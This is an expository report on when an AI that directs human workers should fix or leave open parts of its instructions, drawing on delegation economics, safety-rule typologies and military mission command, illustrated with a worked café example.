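# When an AI Should Leave Room for Human Judgment in the Instructions It Gives

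## What an instruction can specify and what it can leave open

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give people instructions. Scheduling software tells shop staff when to work, routing software tells drivers where to go, and clinical software recommends doses to doctors. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, hire people to run physical errands. These instructions can vary in how much they leave to the person receiving them. An AI can specify every action, or it can give a purpose and a few limits and let the person choose the method. How much the AI specifies affects how well the work gets done and what the job is like for the person doing it.

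Instructions from software are already common. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about tools that allocate schedules or tasks, assign clients to workers or provide task instructions. About 90% of firms in the United States had such tools, compared with 25% in Japan and an average of 69% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Some of these tools contain no AI, so the figures don't measure how many people work for an AI.

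Research on delegation has mostly studied people handing tasks to machines. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat delegation from an AI to a human as a separate and equally relevant case. They also criticize current versions of it, such as those in ride-hailing and logistics, for ignoring workers' welfare. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent systems, covers some of the mechanisms, such as a way for an agent to pause and request input, but no general protocol for an agent to recruit people, pay them and check their work. An AI that directs people therefore has little established practice of its own to follow, and most of what is known about giving people instructions comes from human experience.

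### Discretion and vagueness

A directive is an instruction that an AI gives a person, expecting them to act on it. It may be an order, an assignment or a firm recommendation. Discretion is the set of choices a directive leaves to the person about how, when or whether to act.

*An Essay on Discretion* (Christie, 1986) reviews decades of legal argument about what discretion is. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis held that officials have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose among courses of action, including doing nothing. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three senses of the word. A person may need judgment to apply a standard, may make a decision that nobody can reverse, or may not be bound by any standard at all. Maurice Rosenberg, another legal scholar, described the power to make a decision that nobody will reverse as a right to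 be wrong. His example was a 1961 college football game in which officials mistakenly gave Notre Dame another attempt at a field goal after time had run out. Notre Dame won 17–15, and the result stood.

Christie's own view is that it makes sense to speak of a person's discretion only where that person has to answer to somebody for the choice. If an AI manager tells a worker to "use your judgment", but the worker loses shifts whenever the result differs from the AI's forecast, the worker has less discretion than the wording suggests.

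Deliberate underspecification means leaving a choice open because the person will probably choose better or has a claim to make the choice. Vagueness means failing to tell the person something they needed to know. The two can look identical in writing, and writers on AI sometimes treat them as the same thing. For example, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which covers what goes wrong when people delegate to AI agents, refers to "vague, under-specified" instructions without distinguishing the two.

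An instruction's length doesn't show whether it is complete or vague. "Lock up after the last customer" is six words, and it is complete for a worker who has the keys and knows the alarm code. A two-page memo on freshness, presentation and friendly service that ends with a request for "suitable catering for Thursday's event" is vague because it leaves out the number of guests.

The same instruction can also be clear to one person and vague to another. "Use the usual bread" is enough for a worker who has been there two years, but not for someone on their first morning. Tomašev and colleagues trace some under-specified requests to an experienced person's mistaken assumption about what a less experienced one knows. They add that a large difference in authority can keep the junior person from speaking up, so the person who gave the instruction may never learn that it was vague.

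Albert Cherns's 1976 principle of "minimal critical specification" is a rule of thumb for how much to specify. As Mumford reports it in *Socio-Technical Design*, the principle is to specify what is essential and no more. It comes from socio-technical design, a movement that grew out of London's Tavistock Institute after the Second World War and tried to design jobs and technology together. People often read the principle as advice to give a work group clear objectives and let the group decide how to meet them. According to STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD*, Cherns wanted to keep options open for future job-holders and future contingencies. Ravn (2019), in *Minimal critical specification and collective organisational redesign*, followed one company that redesigned its installation logistics this way, with managers, supervisors and worker representatives taking part. After a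 year the organisation gave the new design a modestly favourable assessment, but Ravn declines to generalise from one case. Whoever applies the principle still has to make the difficult decision about what is essential.

### Action, process and goal rules

In 1998 Hale and Swuste sorted workplace safety rules by how much freedom they leave to the person following them, and Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, later applied the scheme to government regulation. An action rule specifies the behaviour itself, for example that everyone on a construction site wears an approved hard hat. A process rule specifies how to arrive at the behaviour, such as by assessing the risks before starting any new task and controlling the ones found. A goal rule specifies only the result, for example that a factory releases no more than 200 tons of mercury into the air in a year. Even an action rule leaves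 a little open, since somebody has to work out which hats count as approved and whether a visitor to the site office needs one.

Hale and colleagues use a separate scale for how concrete a rule is. The mercury limit is a concrete goal, and "drive safely" is a loose one. With either, a person has to work out how to meet the goal, but with a loose goal they also have to work out what it means, and this is how a goal rule can become vague.

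AI systems have by now run real shops with human staff, but an imaginary café keeps the arithmetic simple. An AI manages the café and has to tell the worker on the morning shift how many sandwiches to make for lunch. As an action rule, the directive might read: "Make 40 sandwiches by 11:30." As a process rule: "At 10:30, check the forecast and the bookings. Start from 40, take off 15 if the forecast shows rain, add one for each booked guest, and make that many by 11:30." As a goal rule with a purpose and limits:

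> Have enough sandwiches for everyone who wants one at lunch, and try to throw away no more than five. We want the regulars to keep coming, but we don't want to waste much food. If you can't do both, put having enough sandwiches first. Follow the food safety rules, spend at most £80 on ingredients, and message me if you need more.

The sentences about the regulars and about putting customers ahead of waste are a statement of intent. This part of a directive explains its purpose and the intended end result, so that the person can adapt when conditions change.

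If it rains, a worker with the action rule still makes 40 and throws away perhaps 15 because there are fewer customers. A worker with the process rule makes 25, provided the forecast showed the rain. A worker with the goal rule can make 20, keep the fillings ready, and make more if the sky clears.

Now suppose the day is dry and a coach with 30 hungry passengers pulls in at noon without a booking. Under the action rule, the worker has no reason to make more sandwiches, and arguably no permission. The process rule also fails, because the coach was not in the bookings and so the procedure gives a number that the worker can see is wrong. Under the goal rule, the worker starts another batch at once and messages the AI if the ingredients bill looks likely to exceed £80. In both cases the worker has local information, meaning facts that they can see and the AI cannot. A process rule can use only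 the kinds of local information that its author anticipated.

The goal rule demands more of the worker. Someone on their first day may have no idea how much a wet Tuesday reduces trade, and would do better with a fixed figure of 40. Hale and colleagues note more generally that whoever turns a goal into behaviour needs the time, motivation, competence and authority to do it. The AI also has to wait until closing to learn how the day went, when it could have checked the count at 11:30 under the action rule.

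According to Hale and colleagues, action rules suit emergencies, which leave little time to decide, and activities in which many people have to predict one another, such as driving on one side of the road. But it takes more action rules than other types of rule to cover the same range of work, and they run into more exceptions, including some where obeying the rule is dangerous. When there are very many rules, people can no longer tell which ones apply, which brings back the uncertainty that detail was supposed to remove. Hale and colleagues drew these points from earlier literature, much of it on firms and their regulators, so they apply to workers and managers only by analogy. In any setting, however, someone has to decide the details, such as whether to have 40 sandwiches, 25 or 70, and the type of rule determines who decides and when.

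Goal rules also differ in how far removed they are from the action. In *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026), a study of robots that act on verbal commands, participants watched demonstrations of a task and wrote the instruction they would give another person. The researchers' scheme distinguishes between naming an action, a physical state to bring about and a higher-level intent. "Forty sandwiches in the cabinet at 11:30" names a state, so it is formally a goal rule, but it leaves the worker hardly any more room than the action rule did.

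### The parts of a directive

Most directives are specific in some respects and open in others. Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation along separate dimensions, including how finely the task is divided, how much autonomy the recipient has and how progress is monitored. When an AI gives a directive to a person, it can specify or leave open at least six parts independently.

| Part | Fixed | Open |
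|---|---|---|
| Goal | Feed the lunch customers | Decide what the café should offer at lunch |
| Method | Follow this recipe in this order | Make them however you like |
| Timing | Ready by 11:30 | Ready when trade picks up |
| Quality standard | 120 grams of filling, cut diagonally | Good enough that you would buy one |
| Permission to depart | Check with me before changing anything | Change the plan if you see a reason |
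| Duty to report back | Send me the count at 11:30 and at closing | Tell me whatever you think I should know |

Permission to depart from an instruction can change how the rest of it works. "Make 40 sandwiches, but change the number if you see a reason, and tell me why" contains an action rule but still lets the worker adjust for both the rain and the coach. The worker starts from the AI's number instead of from nothing, which may suit a newcomer better than the goal alone. An override is any departure from what an algorithm or an AI prescribed, whether or not the worker had permission to make it.

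How much an instruction should specify also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter control over irreversible actions. A surplus sandwich costs a pound or two, but serving the wrong sandwich to a customer with a nut allergy could kill them, so a sensible instruction would specify how to handle allergens and could leave nearly everything else open. Firm limits like these need not undermine the worker's freedom. *In Search of Autonomy* makes the related argument that autonomy at work is an active relationship with an organisation's rules rather than an escape from them.

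### How people write for colleagues and for AI

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the instructions people write for colleagues with those they write for AI. They recruited 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, all with long experience of AI tools. Each participant chose a project that would take a few months, spent 20 minutes describing it for a new human colleague and 20 minutes describing it for an AI, and was then interviewed. Some wrote for the human first and others for the AI first, so that order would not explain the differences.

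The documents for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175 for the human, though lengths varied widely in both sets. Both sets had the same elements, including a motivation, success criteria, milestones and plans for checking in. Petridis and colleagues compare the human version to a compass and the AI version to railway tracks. When writing for colleagues, participants emphasized why the project mattered, suggested possible paths and asked questions ("would you be interested in..."). When writing for the AI, all 16 specified the outputs in detail, eight told it which sources to consult and seven specified when it had to stop and report.

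In the interviews, participants said they expected an AI to follow instructions literally and proceed without pausing. They expected a colleague to infer what was left unsaid, to know the field already and to work better with some ownership of the project. They also kept instructions for a colleague short out of respect for that person's limited attention. One participant planning a home renovation said he would hire a person because that person already knew where to go.

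Participants sometimes wrote explicit permission to explore into the AI version and left it out of the human version, because they took latitude among colleagues for granted. An AI manager probably cannot rely on workers to assume they have discretion when the instructions don't say so. A worker who gets a terse message from software may well think that whatever it leaves out is an oversight or a trap.

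Nobody carried out the instructions in the 32 documents, so the study is evidence of participants' habits and beliefs but cannot show which style gets better work. The sample is small and comes from one technology company, and the models participants had in mind (Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5) are well behind those of late 2026. The findings about colleagues should stay accurate longer than the findings about AI. But participants were picturing a colleague who had already been vetted and hired, and an AI that pays a stranger to run an errand has much less information about the person it is writing to.

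### Two reasons to leave a choice open

An AI might leave the number of sandwiches to the worker because it expects the worker to choose better. Whether the worker actually will depends on their local information and skill, and on the difference of aims, which is the gap between what the worker and the AI would each choose if both knew the same facts. A worker who takes the leftovers home may make too many sandwiches even if they judge the weather well.

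An AI might also leave a choice open because the person has a right to make it. A worker with a bad back has the right to decide whether to lift a heavy crate, even if the AI could predict the injury risk more accurately. Mumford recounts a broader right of this kind in Norway's legislation on working conditions, which let workers demand jobs that offered variety, a chance to learn and "own decision power". *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) identifies a related value. People deciding how much to hand over to AI agents considered what they got out of taking part in the activity themselves, as well as trust and financial benefit. The study is about what people keep back from an AI, so it is only indirect evidence about what an AI should leave to the people it directs.

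As AI improves, only one of the two reasons for leaving the number open becomes weaker. Better forecasts and a camera on the street would shrink the worker's advantage in local information, which would weaken the case based on performance. The worker's claim to some say over their own work would be unaffected. An experiment that measures output can test whether people choose better, but it can't settle which decisions should be theirs by right.

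The question is when an AI should leave a choice to the person it directs, and which parts of the instruction it should still fix. The evidence comes from several fields. Economists have built formal models of when a better-informed subordinate should decide. Under the military doctrine of mission command, a commander orders a result, states its purpose, and leaves the method to the subordinate. Surveys, cohort studies and job redesign trials compare workers with more and less job control, which is a worker's say over their tasks and the use of their skills. Laboratory experiments vary how tight the instructions are, sometimes with an AI giving them, and field studies track workers who may override an algorithm. Records also exist from the first businesses in which AI systems managed human staff. Work on measurement and training bears on how to give a model restraint, the disposition to leave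 open the choices that should be open and fix the rest.

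## Formal models of when to leave a decision to the person doing the work

Economists first approached delegation by asking why a worker would leave choices open to a boss. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) compares an employment contract with a sales contract. In a sales contract, the two sides agree in advance exactly what the seller will deliver, as when a caterer promises 40 sandwiches for Thursday. In an employment contract, the worker lets the boss choose the task later from a limited set, which Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". This suits both sides when nobody knows yet what work will be needed and the worker doesn't much mind which of the acceptable tasks the boss picks.

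Later models deal with when a boss who already has the right to choose should pass it to the worker. Bengt Holmström gave this problem its standard form in the late 1970s, in work that includes the discussion paper *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). A "principal" has the right to decide, and an "agent" knows more about the situation but wants a somewhat different result. The principal can't adjust the agent's pay to fit each decision, so it can only set which choices the agent may make. In this report, the principal is an AI and the agent is a human worker, which reverses the usual sense of "AI agent".

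### The basic rule

Suppose each morning there is a number of sandwiches that is best for the café, and the penalty for missing it is the square of the error. Making two too many gives a penalty of 4, and making ten too many gives 100. Squaring keeps the algebra simple and penalises large errors heavily. It also penalises a surplus and a shortage of the same size equally, which would be wrong for a café that would rather waste food than turn regulars away.

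The AI has a forecast, and the right number equals the forecast plus a surprise that averages zero. The variance of the surprise, V, is its average squared size. If the AI orders the worker to make exactly the forecast number, the worker misses the right number by the size of the surprise each morning, so the average loss is V.

A worker who chooses the number can see the street, but may want something slightly different from the AI and will make some mistakes. Their number is the right number plus b, the difference of aims, plus an error e that averages zero. The squared miss is (b + e)² = b² + 2be + e². The middle term averages zero because e does, which leaves an average loss of b² + s², where s² is the variance of the worker's error. The AI should therefore leave the number to the worker when

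> b² + s² < V

Leaving the decision to the worker is better only if the squared difference between the AI's aim and the worker's, plus the variance of the worker's error, is smaller than the variance that the AI can't see.

Suppose local conditions have a variance of 100, so a surprise of about ten sandwiches is typical. A fixed order then has a loss of 100. If the worker tends to make four sandwiches too many and their judgement has an error variance of 36, leaving the number to them has a loss of 4² + 36 = 52, about half as much. If detailed sales data then cut the AI's uncertainty to 50, a fixed order has a loss of 50, slightly less than the worker's, which is still 52.

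A process rule can lower V without new data. In the café, rain cut trade by 15 sandwiches. If it rains on one morning in three, rain accounts for 225 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 50 of the variance, so the rule "take off 15 if it rains" also lowers the loss to 50.

The AI could also tell the worker its forecast and let the worker choose. The worker then has two estimates, and if their errors are independent, the best way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance. With variances of 50 for the forecast and 36 for the worker's own estimate, the weights are about 42% and 58%. The combined estimate has an error variance of 1/(1/50 + 1/36), or about 21. The difference in aims adds 16, so the total is about 37, which is better than either the order or the unaided worker.

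| Who decides, and with what | Loss when the AI's uncertainty is 100 | Loss when it is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives a fixed order | 100 | 50 |
| Worker decides alone | 52 | 52 |
| Worker decides, knowing the AI's forecast | 42 | 37 |
| AI decides, after an honest report from the worker | 26 | 21 |

The gain from sharing shrinks if the worker and the AI are often wrong on the same days, perhaps because both look at the same weather app. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the loss rises from 37 to 47. The gain also shrinks if the worker gives the forecast the wrong weight. A worker who copies the AI's number, for example, adds no information, and over-reliance on AI advice is common enough that experimenters have studied it.

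The AI also has to estimate b and s², which it can do by comparing the worker's numbers with what turned out to be right. The average gap estimates b, and the spread around that average estimates s². After 30 mornings, the estimate of b would typically be within about one sandwich of the true value. The worker has to have chosen freely on those mornings, so an AI that always gives a fixed order never collects the evidence that would show it should stop.

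### Asking for a report instead

In the table's last row, the worker reports what they see and the AI decides. The loss is 16 lower than when the worker decides with the same information, because the AI can use the worker's estimate without adding the worker's extra four sandwiches. If people always reported honestly, and reporting took no time or effort, an AI would never need to hand over a decision to improve accuracy.

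But a worker who wants more sandwiches than the AI does has a reason to exaggerate. If the AI learns to subtract four from every report, the worker can add eight. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) traces the standard analysis to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed in 1982 that diverging preferences limit how much information such reports can carry.

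The limit can be severe. Suppose the worker knows the right number exactly, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere between about 23 and 57, which again gives a variance of 100. If the worker's and the AI's aims differ by 4, the most informative report the AI can believe has only two values, "quiet" for 23 to 32 and "busy" for 32 to 57. The AI makes about 27 sandwiches after the first report and 45 after the second. When the right number is 32, the worker wants 36 and likes 27 and 45 equally, so has no reason to move the boundary. The AI's average loss is 41, compared with 16 if it lets the worker choose.

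Dessein (2002) proved a more general version in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. A principal does better by handing the decision to a better-informed agent than by asking for a report, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the café example, handing over the decision is better until the difference of aims reaches ten sandwiches, and by then no believable report carries any information. Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A worker who expects a veto may adjust the proposal towards what the AI is likely to accept, which leaves the AI with less of the information it wanted. An instruction such as "Choose the number, but check with me first" may therefore be a poor compromise.

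There are exceptions, and some apply well to AI managers. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that a worker's reports can become more informative when the size of the conflict depends on what the worker has seen, and then either asking or delegating can work better. Asking can also work better when the manager has its own information, as an AI with years of sales records does. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen found in *Accept or Reject?* (2014) that, for a yes-or-no decision, an uninformed principal does equally well by asking for advice or by delegating, provided the agent's bias is small. Laboratory experiments on such games typically find that people are often more honest than the theory assumes.

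A café worker has little to gain by lying about the rain, and the AI can check many reports against the till. In such cases the main obstacle to reporting is practical, because the worker has to notice what matters, put it into words and wait for an answer, perhaps with a queue at the counter.

### Permitted ranges

The AI can also leave part of the choice open. Suppose again that the right number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 23 and 57, and that the worker sees it exactly but wants to make four more. The AI could say, "Make as many as you think we need, up to 53." The limit binds only when the right number is above about 49, because only then would the worker exceed 53. The right number averages 53 on those mornings, so 53 is also the best single number the AI could order for them. With the limit, the average loss falls from 16 to about 13.5.

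That is a small gain for an extra rule, but when the aims differ by 8, the best limit drops to 49 and the loss falls from 64 to 44. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, analysed the general problem, in which a principal commits to a set of permitted decisions and the agent picks a favourite from it. They found that the best set is a single unbroken range under certain conditions, which hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

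Limits also reduce the harm from rare, large mistakes, even when there is no difference in aims. If the worker badly misreads the signs one morning in 50 and makes 40 sandwiches too many, that mistake adds 1,600/50 = 32 to the average loss, nearly as much as all of the worker's ordinary errors. If 40 sandwiches were needed that morning, a limit of 53 would reduce the 32 to about 3.

In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's model, a manager should permit fewer projects as the manager's and worker's interests become more likely to conflict. The manager has three possible projects, A, B and C, and only the worker knows which of four situations they are in. In three of them, both want the same project. In the fourth, A is worth 120 to the manager and 10 to the worker, C is worth 10 to the manager and 120 to the worker, and B is worth 80 to each. If the three situations in which they agree have a combined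 probability above 70%, the manager should permit all three projects. Between about 52% and 70%, the manager should forbid C, even though both sometimes want it. Below 52%, the manager should insist on A.

Semenov studied an agent who may turn out to know nothing, like a worker on their first morning. Such an agent should get less discretion, and if the bias is small or medium, the best set of permitted choices has a gap in it. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) models an agent who can distinguish only a limited number of situations. For a medium bias, bringing the agent's aims slightly closer to the principal's doesn't necessarily give the agent more freedom, and greater uncertainty about conditions may not either. The usual intuition is that both justify more discretion, but an AI should treat these as good guesses that can fail.

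All these limits depend on the AI knowing the range of possible events. When the coach brings 30 hungry passengers, the right number rises to about 70, and a firm limit of 53 would then do more harm than the worker's bias did. The earlier café directive dealt with this through a spending limit and an instruction to send a message if the worker needed more.

### The effect on initiative

The discussion so far has assumed that the worker knows things without effort. In practice, somebody has to ring the coach company or walk down the street to see whether the market is open. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models what happens when finding out takes effort. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a choice will usually approve whatever a well-informed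 subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

In one model, a boss and a subordinate each make an effort to learn which project is best. If the boss keeps formal authority and learns the answer, the subordinate's research is wasted, so the subordinate puts in less effort the more likely the boss is to know. Handing over formal authority increases the subordinate's effort, because the boss can no longer overrule the result. But the boss then has to accept the subordinate's favourite even when a better project is available.

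Suppose, in a simple case, that the best option is worth 100 to the café and the worker's favourite is worth 80 on average. The worker benefits half as much from the AI's favourite as from their own. The AI knows the best option with probability E, and the burden of the worker's effort rises with the square of that effort. The worker then finds out with probability 1 − E if the AI keeps the decision and 1 − E/2 if it hands the decision over. The café's expected gain is as follows.

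| Chance that the AI already knows the best option | AI keeps the decision | AI hands it over |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69 | 73 |
| 60% | 73 | 74 |
| 90% | 91 | 85 |

Keeping the decision and leaving it to the worker do equally well when the AI knows the best option two times out of three. If the AI knows it more often than that, the extra effort a worker makes when given the decision adds too little to make up for the loss of control. Aghion and Tirole likewise predict that bosses will keep the decisions they know well from experience.

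In Aghion and Tirole's model, overload is one of several things that encourage initiative even when the boss keeps formal authority. A manager with too many people to supervise can't look into everything, and so leaves many choices to them. Aghion and Tirole argue that, in a sense, the best-designed organisations are always overloaded. An AI manager that can check every workstation every minute doesn't have this limit, so its workers lose the freedom that a busy human manager would have left them by accident. To get the same initiative, the AI would have to commit to staying out of some decisions, and keep to that even when it could easily improve on the worker's choice.

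Aghion and Tirole call one form of partial delegation contingent delegation. The worker can start without approval, and the boss can stop the work later, but stopping it is hard enough that the boss does so only for serious mistakes. Workers who hold the right to decide also have more reason to share information, because they always benefit from a better-informed boss. Subordinates without that right may keep quiet for fear that the boss will use the information to overrule them, especially when their aims are far apart.

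### When several people have to coordinate

Suppose one worker prepares bread and another prepares fillings. Each has the same difference of aims and error variance as before, so each loses 52 when deciding alone. Rolls are no use without fillings, so we add the squared mismatch between the two workers' numbers to each worker's loss. If their errors are independent, the mismatch has a variance of 36 + 36 = 72. Each worker's total loss is then 124, compared with 100 under a fixed order that both follow.

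The workers could also talk to each other. If they compare estimates honestly and both use the average, the error variance drops to 18 and the mismatch disappears, so the loss is 16 + 18 = 34. The instruction "Agree on a number between you by 10:30" requires them to coordinate and sets a deadline, but lets them choose the number.

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) examines whether people will be honest with each other. In its model, two division managers each know their own local conditions and care more about their own division than about the whole firm. According to the notes *Alonso Dessein Matouschek (2008)* (2010), each division loses (d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)², where d₁ is its decision, θ₁ is its local condition, d₂ is the other division's decision, and δ measures how much coordination matters. The firm can let the managers talk and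 then decide separately, or have them report to a headquarters that decides for both.

As coordination becomes more important, the managers become more honest with each other because both want to avoid an expensive mismatch, but less honest with headquarters. They expect headquarters to impose a compromise, so they exaggerate their own case. Leaving the decisions to the managers can therefore be best even when coordination matters a great deal, if their interests are reasonably well aligned. Alonso and colleagues give the example of General Motors in 1923. Its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas, and left the division managers' authority intact.

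In the same model, central decisions are better when managers strongly favour their own divisions and the need for coordination is large. Managers always tell headquarters at least as much as they tell each other, and according to the Kellogg School's summary of the paper, headquarters can be better informed than any manager without observing anything itself. *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015) showed that a centralised firm can adapt better to local information even when local managers know more and have almost no conflict of interest. An AI that exchanges messages with every worker on a shift resembles these headquarters, so the worker who knows one counter best isn't necessarily the right one to decide for the whole café.

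### When the AI knows more than the person

Most of these models assume that the person doing the work is better informed, but the AI may know more about some decisions. For example, an AI that manages hundreds of cafés might have records of thousands of mornings like this one, while the worker has seen a few dozen.

An AI with that kind of advantage has a low V. If its uncertainty about the café fell to 10, a fixed order would result in a loss of 10, while letting the worker decide with the forecast would result in a loss of about 24. An honest report from the worker would still reduce the AI's loss from 10 to about 8. On these numbers, the AI should give an order and ask the worker to mention anything unusual.

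The same AI may have no such advantage in the café's other decisions, because it lacks much of the information that matters in a kitchen. It may forecast lunch trade better than any worker but still know less than a worker does about which fridge is faulty. V therefore has to be set separately for each decision.

### Whose loss counts

The basic rule counts any departure from the AI's aim as a loss. Economists call these departures bias. The word fits when a worker makes extra sandwiches to take home, but it fits less well when a worker makes fewer because slicing at full speed hurts their wrist.

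When the AI's uncertainty is 50, the order narrowly wins, with a loss of 50 against 52 for discretion. That comparison leaves out the worker's losses, measured from the number the worker would want. Under the order, the worker loses 50 from the AI's uncertainty and 16 from the difference in aims, for a total of 66. Under discretion, the worker loses only 36, from their own errors. If the two sides are weighted equally, the total loss is 116 under the order and 88 under discretion. Equal weighting is a moral judgement that can't be derived from data on sandwiches, and so is giving the worker's interests no weight.

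Aghion and Tirole reach part of this conclusion by arguing from self-interest. A worker who values control over a decision will accept lower pay or give up control of something else to get it. So a boss should hand over the choices that matter little to the firm and a lot to the worker, such as clothing and hairstyle. They also think contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal. The bargaining argument has a weakness as a guide for AI managers, because it protects only people who can afford to refuse the job.

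The AI's own target can also be wrong, because designers sometimes give an AI an incomplete objective, as Tomašev and colleagues note. Suppose the café's owner wants six more sandwiches than the AI aims for, because the AI learned to minimise waste and nobody told it how much the regulars matter. Measured from the owner's target, the fixed order loses 50 + 6² = 86. The worker who makes four more than the AI wants is only two short of the owner's target, and loses 2² + 36 = 40. The AI's calculation still favours the order, because it measures losses from the wrong target. If the worker instead preferred four fewer than the AI wants, leaving the choice open would lose 10² + 36 = 136 and make the error worse. When many workers depart from the AI's number in the same direction, the AI has a reason to ask the owner about the target before it tightens the instruction.

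People can also disagree even when they have the same interests and information. Van den Steen models a principal and an agent who openly disagree about which decision is most likely to succeed, although neither has private information. Sharing forecasts doesn't resolve this kind of disagreement, and neither side can settle it by calling the other biased. An AI that treats its own belief as the right answer will overestimate the loss from the worker's choices.

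### A framework for AI delegation

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed their delegation framework in February 2026 and reported no experiments. The framework is useful here mainly because they name features of a task that squared error leaves out.

Criticality is how severe the consequences of failure are, reversibility is how far the effects can be undone, and verifiability is how easily somebody can check the result. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter control over irreversible or critical actions, with narrower permissions, closer oversight and in some cases human approval.

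The basic rule only partly supports giving orders when the stakes are high. If every mistake does ten times as much harm, both sides of the inequality are multiplied by ten, so the same person should still decide. High stakes favour an order only if the AI is the better judge, or if the worker is more likely to make irreparable mistakes. A nurse who can see that a patient is getting worse should have more room to depart from a dosing instruction when the stakes are high. High stakes do justify spending more on checks and on limits that rule out disasters.

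Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task until someone can check each piece precisely. This makes failures easier to catch, but it also gives a human recipient a long series of small, exact assignments. They also warn that AI delegators should avoid making people feel micromanaged or undervalued, but they don't explain how to do both. One possible compromise is to check results closely and let the person choose the method, although they call for monitoring the process when a task is long, critical or sensitive to how someone does it.

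Two of the framework's concepts concern how people respond to authority. The first is the authority gradient, a term from aviation for the gap in authority that can keep a junior person quiet. Tomašev and colleagues want an AI to be assertive enough to challenge a clear human error and open enough to accept a valid override, with the balance depending on how critical the task is. The second is the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a person carries out without thinking critically about them. It resembles Simon's area of acceptance, but Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a hazard, whereas Simon saw acceptance as part of a bargain. A worker who follows every routine message without asking whether it makes sense may follow a mistaken one too, even with permission to depart from the AI's number.

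Tomašev and colleagues propose adding friction where uncertainty is high, for example by asking a person to justify a decision. They would leave routine work alone so that people don't tire of constant requests. They also suggest giving recipients more authority as their records improve. In the basic rule, a good record is evidence that b and s² are small.

They also suggest that an AI should sometimes give people tasks it would otherwise have assigned elsewhere, so that they keep their skills, and give junior staff work at the edge of their ability, withdrawing help as they improve. Under the basic rule, a new café worker with an error variance of 120 should get a fixed number, since 16 + 120 is more than 100. But someone who only follows a fixed number has little chance to learn how a wet Tuesday affects trade, and their error variance may stay at 120. Letting the worker choose within a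 narrow range for a few mornings would waste some sandwiches now but could make them the better judge later.

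## Mission command in military doctrine and practice

Armies dealt with this problem long before economists modeled it. A general who sends an officer over the next hill soon knows less about the fighting than that officer does, and for most of history generals could not send new orders in time. Many Western armies now address this by teaching mission command, which leaves the method to the officer on the spot.

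According to the U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), Prussian reformers developed mission command after Napoleon defeated their army at Jena. They realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, promoted the practice under the name *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"), and German regulations adopted it in 1888. Moltke thought that commanders who kept intervening took on other people's work and soon had more than they could manage.

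In a passage that Payne (2019) quotes in *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, Moltke writes that higher authorities should give shorter and more general orders, and that each level below adds the precision it needs. Commanders closer to the action then set details such as the route and the hour of departure.

U.S. Army doctrine lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Only commander's intent and mission orders concern the content of an instruction. The other five concern the people who give and receive it, so an AI that learned to write instructions like a good commander would have copied only two of the principles.

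### What a mission order contains

A mission order is an ordinary order that gives the mission, the units taking part, the commander's intent and outline plan, each unit's task and the reason for it, and as few coordinating instructions as possible. The commander leaves out how to do the tasks, along with anything that standing procedures cover or everyone already knows.

The commander's intent is the military form of a statement of intent. It can have three parts. The purpose explains how the operation serves the wider effort, which goes beyond the reason already given in the mission. Key tasks are things that the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of ground, and each has its own stated purpose. The end state describes the conditions that the commander wants when the operation is over. For the café, it might read:

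> Purpose: people who work nearby should be able to rely on us for lunch. Key task: keep food on the counter until 2 pm, because someone who finds it empty may not come back. End state: everyone who wanted lunch has had it, little food has been thrown away, and the kitchen is ready for tomorrow.

This doesn't mention sandwiches, so a worker whose bread delivery fails could make soup.

The Army says a commander's intent is probably too long if it runs past a brief paragraph. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it without the order in front of them. Commanders write it themselves and, where possible, deliver it in person so that people can ask questions.

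Older Army regulations offer two useful tests of how much an order should include. Under the 1905 regulations, an order should contain everything that the subordinate had no power to decide alone, and nothing more. Under the 1939 regulations, it should contain everything that the subordinate had to know to carry out the mission, and nothing more. The 1905 test protects the subordinate's discretion, but an order could pass it and still be too vague to pass the 1939 test, for example by leaving the method open without mentioning that a bridge is down.

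### Disciplined initiative and detailed orders

Initiative is "disciplined" when subordinates follow their orders until those orders no longer suit the situation, and then act to achieve the commander's intent. In the Army, subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to do this. They should first consider whether the action furthers the intent and whether the benefit is worth the risk of disrupting coordination with other units. If there is time, they contact the commander and recommend a course of action; otherwise they act and report when they can.

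As far as possible, subordinates also report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. A café worker might write to the AI, "I'm making 20 more for the coach party unless you tell me not to." A slow reply won't make the worker miss the lunch rush, and the AI can still object if it knows the passengers have brought packed lunches.

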